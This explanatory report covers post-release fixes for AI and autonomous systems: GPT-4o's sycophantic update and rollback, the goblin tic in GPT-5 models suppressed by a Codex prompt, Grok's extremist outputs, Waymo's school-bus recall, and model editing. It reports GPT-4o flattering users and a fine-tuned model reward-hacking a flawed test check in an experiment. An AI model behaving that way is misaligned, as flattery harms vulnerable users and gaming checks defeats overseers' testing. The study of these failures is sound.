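Before a release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Separate safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

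OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well on such a test, so the result was weak evidence that the update was good for users, however many took part.

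Averages can also hide harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few to affect an overall approval score. Early reactions can mislead too, since a compliment that is pleasant once can become tiresome or harmful after weeks. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

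Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI was warned and released the model anyway.

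OpenAI explains that the update did well in tests and that trial users liked it, but that subjective impressions from "vibe checks" were less favourable. Relying on the test and trial results would have been reasonable if they had covered sycophancy. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls letting those results overrule the vibe checks the biggest mistake of the episode.

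### What the rollback restored

The main advantage of a rollback is that the developer already knows how the old version behaves. Hundreds of millions of people had used the previous GPT-4o for about a month, so OpenAI could restore it without first finding out which part of the new training had gone wrong.

But OpenAI could only undo the April update as a whole, so users lost its improvements along with the flattery. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update had made GPT-4o better at deciding when to save memories and at solving science and mathematics problems.

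The rollback also changed only the weights. When a user reopened a conversation from that weekend, the restored model's input still included several flattering replies, and it may well have continued in the same tone through in-context learning.

More seriously, the older version was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI had gone back to a late March model known internally as GG, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT went on acting as an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't match each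 case to a version, but Altman had received strange emails about "incredible" conversations as early as March, so the April update can't have been the only cause.

### Retraining and new tests

A rollback cannot remove a fault that every available version shares. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. This comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because OpenAI had trained it on the same kind of score. Early trials with real users provide better evidence, although OpenAI measured those results too. In them, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This correction took more than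 three months, compared with about a day for the rollback.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its approval process for updates, to let personality or reliability problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. In October 2025 it added an evaluation of emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

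These tests cover a failure that OpenAI now knows about, but the company acknowledged that tests won't catch everything and that some problems will first appear in real use. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. Even after a bad score, OpenAI might have released the update because users liked it in A/B tests.

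Monitoring after release can make up for some of this. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but more replies triggered content flags. OpenAI's automated monitoring detected this because it was already counting such flags.

### Copies outside the developer's control

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the weights never left its own servers. Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download can't take a version back.

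In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released such a model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on the code and model sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion started by the user Walmart-the-bag alongside one of these copies, people praised the model and thanked the person who had posted it. One said they had downloaded it before Microsoft took it down.

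The model might have passed the test that Microsoft missed. But if the test had later revealed a serious problem, the company could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. OpenAI is in the same position with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. It can correct the models it runs on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's computers.

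### The version some users wanted back

When GPT-5 arrived that month, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, and old conversations opened in the new model. Willison records the complaints and how quickly OpenAI gave in in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

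Many of the complaints were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts under the hashtag #Keep4o, describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers. Others wrote of a personal attachment to the model, which appeared in 402 of the posts (27%). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) reports that the strength of this attachment made Altman uneasy.

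*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts that shared a hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. The hashtag attracts people who object to the model's removal, so these figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and human checks of its sorting are still incomplete.

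After GPT-4o became available again, users who chose it did not always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This protected people in distress, but it also took GPT-4o away in the conversations where some users valued it most.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, so the notice it had promised was fifteen days. Business and education customers could use the model inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. The company explained that newer models were now warmer and had adjustable personalities, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users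 are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people called for petitions and others tried to build their own versions.

Keeping every old version available isn't cheap, because a model with few users often runs with partly empty batches. What some users want also conflicts with what is good for others. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5 by OpenAI's measure, and some of the warmth people missed was probably the sycophancy that the company had trained away.

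Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for its users. The April failure supports this, because OpenAI missed a bad habit that its launch tests didn't measure, and it can lose a useful habit in the same way when it moves to a new model. Longer notice at least gives users time to find out what has changed. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. It also promises at least six months' notice for generally available models in the API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster removal.

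The API never offered a permanent copy of the GPT-4o that most people remember. Developers could use chatgpt-4o-latest, the changing version from ChatGPT, until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In March 2025, the company had planned to put that month's improvements into a fixed, dated version, but Wu found in August 2026 that the newest dated version was still from November 2024. OpenAI will shut down that version on 14 January 2027.

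## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the instruction that suppressed it

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because the previous version was only a month old and nearly as capable. Going back is much less attractive when a fault builds up over several generations of models. From November 2025 to April 2026, successive GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, mostly in metaphors. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI found its cause too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5, so its coding agent, Codex, ran that model with an instruction not to talk about goblins.

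### A rise across several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming. It gave no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare.

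A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities, which are settings that add a description of tone to the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

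A playful prompt encourages playful metaphors, so the Nerdy figure alone doesn't show that training had gone wrong. But a third of the goblin mentions came from other settings, and mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next. This led OpenAI to suspect that its training on personalities was amplifying the habit.

### How a reward for one personality spread

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had no effect on the score, this would happen in about half.

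The signal may have favoured playfulness in general rather than the words themselves, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. The effect on the model is much the same either way, because reinforcement learning makes a whole high-scoring answer more likely, including any incidental words.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the input. Yet it found that the words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so training under one prompt can change its behaviour under another. OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and if these include rewarded answers with the word "goblin", the next round of training directly trains the model to use it.

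OpenAI's evidence is strong but circumstantial, since the post reports no training run that left the reward out. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a smaller controlled experiment. They had a model include the word "goblin" in every answer to ordinary questions, then fine-tuned other copies on those answers under one fixed system prompt. When that prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that sentence, where the copy's rate of mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

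This result seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but it changed when the model had already received some goblin training without a system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the specific prompt.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Only without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
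| Without a system prompt, then with the specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under the specific prompt barely affected its answers under other prompts. In a model that had already gone through the earlier round of training, the same training raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's feedback loop could have worked similarly if goblin answers from the Nerdy setting were included in ordinary training examples and later personality training built on them. But the experiment used small models that learned by copying examples, all of which contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's much larger models also learned from scores. Its results make the explanation more plausible but don't show how much each part of the loop contributed.

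Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the spread. During goblin training under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a penalty for changing the answers the model gave with no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, a model of about four billion weights, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed about as common. A developer could in principle use such a penalty to confine a quirk to one personality.

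### Why the correction missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If Nerdy's users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI did record a drop for GPT-5.4's reasoning version. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

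Changing the reward and the data helps only models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A wider search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality that had produced it. OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy responses.

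This can happen whenever a developer starts training a model before people have found all the faults in the previous one. GPT-5.5 came less than six months after GPT-5.1, and OpenAI needed about four of those months to get from the first count to the cause. The goblin habit was also unusually easy to trace, because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count in billions of answers and search for in training data. A tendency to flatter people, or to skip a check when writing code, could pass from one model to the next in the same way, but it would be harder to trace because no single word would identify it.

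OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company could have delayed the release to train the model further, but more training takes time, requires new safety tests and can disturb other behaviour. An instruction was a more proportionate response to a harmless habit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) places the release in the week before OpenAI's explanation of 29 April.

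### What the instruction changed

People learned of the instruction because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version. In the excerpt Gizmodo printed, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins", names five other creatures, and extends the ban to all animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It directly follows a rule that an answer's tone must match the model's personality. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, reports that the ban appears twice in base instructions of more than 3,500 words.

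An instruction like this becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Suppose the model is describing an error in a program and has just written "a sneaky little". Without the instruction, it might give "bug" a probability of 50% and "goblin" 20% (these numbers are invented). With the instruction earlier in the text, the same weights might give "goblin" only 1%. The correction needs no training because it changes the input rather than the weights, so the tendency to write "goblin" is still in the weights.

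An edited instruction also takes effect at once, starting with the next conversation that includes it, because Codex places its instructions ahead of the user's text. OpenAI had relied on this speed when it first responded to GPT-4o's flattery.

The instruction corrects only products whose prompts include it. OpenAI says it added the instruction to Codex. A company that builds its own software on GPT-5.5 writes its own prompt, so it would have to notice the goblin habit and add a similar instruction itself.

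Codex's users could also remove the instruction, because the program keeps a copy on their computers. OpenAI published a short command for people who wanted to "let the creatures run free". It copies the instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. A user could remove a safety rule stored there in the same way, so a developer has to enforce such rules in the weights or on its own servers.

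OpenAI hasn't said how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex with and without the instruction banning them. Slashdot quotes a report that users complained about goblins in unrelated conversations, but those complaints are anecdotal and don't show whether the instruction was present.

### How reliably models follow instructions

Developers intend the system prompt to have the highest authority. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of instruction conflicts across languages, describes the usual order, in which the user's message comes second and text from tools such as a search engine comes third. Models have to learn this order in training, and some learn it poorly.

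*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory instructions on topics such as language, formatting and tone. The test put one instruction in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then compared the results with those when both were in the user's message. On a scale where zero means the system prompt carries no extra weight, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b +0.20. Two Llama models scored −0.29 and −0.26, which means they followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt. The same system-prompt correction can therefore be more effective in some models than in others.

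Models can fail to follow complex instructions even when none of them conflict. *IFHierBench* (2026) tested seven leading models on 600 prompts with rules that a program could check. The models did well on flat lists of rules, but their accuracy fell sharply when rules were nested inside other rules, and the best model only just exceeded 50%. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer. The goblin ban is simple by comparison, though its exception for relevant creatures calls for some judgement. However, it shares a prompt with thousands of words of other rules, and a coding session can add many thousands more words.

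The goblin ban also has to counteract a habit that training put into the weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had accepted no harmful requests, to accept them. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned model accepted every harmful request. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it accepted 26.2%. That reduction of about three-quarters would be a good result for mentions of goblins but a poor one for dangerous requests.

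In another of their experiments, an instruction had no visible effect. They used reinforcement learning to train the same model on programming problems with a flawed automatic check, which the model could pass by supplying its own empty test. Researchers call this "reward hacking". Under the prompt used in training, the model cheated this way and gave a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers. Under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking, it did so in 53.6%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that a small model doesn't connect the term "reward hacking" with what it is doing. A ban on a specific word is harder to misunderstand in that way, so the goblin instruction probably worked better than this one.

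### Grok, where the instructions caused the fault

Changing a system prompt can cause a fault as quickly as it can suppress one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

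xAI reversed the change. In its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. A prompt change also skips the days or weeks of training and testing in which colleagues can object to new weights. According to SpaceDaily, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

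Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead blamed a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July that accidentally restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, these instructions included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was answering.

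Both sets of instructions were in place when the worst posts appeared, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. xAI removed both. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the "politically incorrect" directive was gone by Tuesday 8 July. xAI also froze the account on X, deleted the outdated code and published a new system prompt. The measures it promised in May had not prevented a second failure, perhaps because the outdated instructions came from other code rather than an edit to the published prompt.

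Wccftech quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in that xAI could correct the fault without retraining. But the instruction to be blunt contained no praise of Hitler, and it brought out something the weights could already produce. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first train on unfiltered text from the internet, and that the changes seemed to encourage Grok to reproduce toxic content. Deleting the instructions made such output unlikely again, much as the goblin ban made mentions of goblins unlikely, and neither change altered the weights.

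### After GPT-5.5

Models that OpenAI began training after March 2026 should mention goblins less often, since the reward and many of the examples were gone. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count for any of them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The complaint it cites about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is that the model's prose is dense and takes more effort to read.

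OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and provides a prompt that bans words and phrases such as "delve", "leverage" and "Bottom Line:". The list doesn't include goblins. This is weak evidence that the habit has faded, because OpenAI would probably have included a tic that developers still complained about. The guide also describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to conflicting ones, which can make it pause mid-task. Each new ban a developer adds is therefore more likely to work than with earlier models, but also more likely to interfere with another instruction.

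## Waymo's software updates for stopped school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. Every US state requires drivers to stop for these buses, which signal with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a swinging arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so outsiders had a better view of this problem than of OpenAI's goblin instruction, where they can't tell how well the fix worked.

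### How a new release caused the fault

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the older features would move the car out of the way, past the bus. As in GPT-4o's April update, the fault came from a combination of parts that had each seemed harmless.

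Driverless cars usually use a neural network to predict the movements of other road users, so the August release may well have included new weights, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this. In its brief description of the fix, Waymo says the software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying still for a bus with its signals on. Engineers could make this change by adding a fixed rule that overrides the network or by retraining the network on more encounters with buses.

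NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every relevant software change since March 2020 and for the tests behind its decisions. Answers to such requests often stay confidential. The public copy of Waymo's reply to a similar request, about a car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, has blank spaces for the causes, tests and software changes.

### From a logged incident to a new version on every car

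The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo's monitoring recorded the event. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

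Waymo says it installed the update after "successful validation" but gives no further detail. Developers of driverless cars normally replay recorded encounters in a simulator with the new software in control, and vary them, for example by having a child step out later than in the recording. They then try the software on a track, or on roads with a person ready to take over. Installing it on a few cars at a time tests it further, since the developer can stop the rollout if those cars make errors.

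This is the usual release cycle, so a citation doesn't change the car that received it. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a school district official named Pickford, who observed that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". That was literally true between releases. But a ticket corrects only one driver, while Waymo's hotfix reached every car in the fleet 18 days after the decision to release it, including cars in cities where nobody had reported a problem. No city could retrain all its human drivers that fast. Fleet-wide updating had also spread the fault to every car in September.

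Waymo had already installed the fix before the recall of 10 December, and the recall added no further correction. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a remedy. Waymo owns the cars, so it had no customers or dealers to notify. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office had emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

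### Violations before and after

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August and 14 November. Community Impact (2025) reports the next violation, and Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) gives the total as of mid-January.

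| Date | State of the software | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Installation of the hotfix begins | 14 |
| 14 November | Hotfix on part of the fleet | 19 |
| 17 November | Hotfix on every car | 19 |
| 1 December | Hotfix on every car | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | Hotfix on every car | 24 |

The five violations after 5 November alarmed the district most, because Waymo had written to it that day saying that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But all five happened before Waymo had finished installing the hotfix, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The violations therefore aren't a fair test of the fix, though they do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

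The five violations after 17 November are a fairer test of the fix. They occurred over a little more than eight weeks, but schools were closed for roughly three of those for Thanksgiving and the winter break. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight violations in the remaining five weeks or so. Even if the fix had made no difference, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer. The Austin figures are therefore consistent with a moderate improvement or none, but not with a complete fix.

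A fix can work as intended and still leave violations that have other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven were unrelated to that fault and outside the scope of the correction.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent answered its question incorrectly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the violation from video. The car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered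 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the car's predictions would not have corrected the agent's error. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to train its agents better, or program the car to stay stopped when its cameras detect flashing lights, whatever the agent answers.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and still fail

Cars encounter stopped school buses much less often than red traffic lights, so engineers have few recorded examples for training and testing, and these differ in important ways. In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation in October 2025, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. In Austin on 12 January, the car faced the bus across a five-lane road. A car's cameras can't see the stop arm from some angles, and low sun can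 make flashing lights hard to detect.

In December 2025 Waymo brought two cars to Austin and spent four hours collecting data around seven buses of different makes. The district then had "another two or three violations", according to Ekbatani. Four hours is not long to cover the conditions a car could meet, since seven makes of bus, four directions of approach, five road layouts and three kinds of light alone would give 420 combinations. A simulator can run all of them, but only as realistically as its designers can reproduce them.

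Even a test with no failures leaves room for a failure rate that matters. Suppose a car wrongly passes a bus with probability p at each encounter. The chance of no violations in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

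Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The table assumes 3,000.

| Encounters without a violation | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Half a school day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 week |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 weeks |

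The failure rate was low. If Austin's 1.5 violations a week had been the only ones among 3,000 weekly encounters, the rate would have been 1 in 2,000. Software with that rate would get through a test of 1,000 encounters without a violation about 60% of the time, so engineers could see a perfect result and release a fix that had changed nothing.

Ten weeks without a violation across the whole fleet would support a much stronger claim, provided that future encounters resemble past ones and the software stays the same. Strictly speaking, a new release restarts the count. A single violation in n encounters raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

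Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate from the violations without knowing how many times its vehicles encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested this number for each vehicle.

### Waymo's case for staying on the road

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, but Waymo refused. A pause would have immediately prevented further violations during those hours without new software, much as Google stopped wrong health answers by withholding the overviews. It would also have cancelled every harmless trip.

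Waymo had reasonable arguments in its defence. The August fault had caused no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus that a Waymo car did. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures for driving in general, compared with human drivers: 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. If these figures are right, replacing Waymo's trips with human-driven ones would probably cause more injuries overall.

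But averages over all driving can hide a weakness in one rare situation, just as approval scores hid the harm GPT-4o did to a few users. Waymo's comparison with human drivers around school buses would address that situation directly, but Waymo made the claim within three weeks of finishing the update and did not publish a rate for its cars or for human drivers. The district could not check the claim, and its cameras kept recording violations.

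### The regulator's second look

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the incident total is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

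Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then. For example, if NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next four, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to about 6. The figure still confirms that more than a few incidents happened after the update.

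Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is correct, it is better evidence than anything the company had at the time of the recall. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November. By the rule of three, zero citations over those weeks puts the upper bound at 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that Waymo's cars drove as much at bus times and that the district issued citations in the same way as before. The record would also be evidence for the later software, after changes Waymo hasn't described, and not for the hotfix of November 2025.

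Other rare situations have led to more recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. All the affected cars had an interim remedy by the time Waymo filed the report in May. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closures into construction sites. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two recalls of all 4,488 driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, much like the fault behind the June recall. The other was for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. This resembles the school-bus fault, since the car stops correctly and then sets off too soon.

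## Experiments that write a correction into the weights

Google could stop the advice to eat rocks without changing the model, because the advice came from a web page. If the mistake had been in the weights, a developer would have had to change them so that the model no longer treated rocks as food, without affecting anything else it could do. Researchers can now get a model to give a new answer almost every time, but they find it much harder to change everything that follows from that answer without changing anything else.

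### What a correction about rocks should change

The scope of this correction is wider than one question, but it has limits.

| Question | What the correction should do |
|---|---|
| How many rocks should I eat a day? | Change the answer to none |
| What is a healthy serving of pebbles? | Change the answer, since this is the same question in other words |
| Can I add gravel to a salad for crunch? | Change the answer, since it follows from the correction |
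| Is rock salt safe to cook with? | Nothing |
| How do I make rock candy? | Nothing |
| Why do chickens swallow grit? | Nothing, since the stones grind up the birds' food |

Wording is a poor guide to this boundary. The answer to the rock salt question should stay the same, even though the question shares a word with the original mistake. The gravel question needs a new answer, although its wording has almost nothing in common with the mistake.

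Researchers who edit models usually measure how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question, how often it does so when the question is paraphrased, and how often it keeps its old answers to other questions, which they call locality or specificity. Later tests measure how often the model correctly answers questions about the consequences of the edit, and models do much worse on them.

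### Why a correction spills over

A network stores information about different things in the same weights, so changing one answer tends to change others. This happens even in a single layer. The layer receives a key, which is a list of numbers that represents the input, and multiplies the key by its weights.

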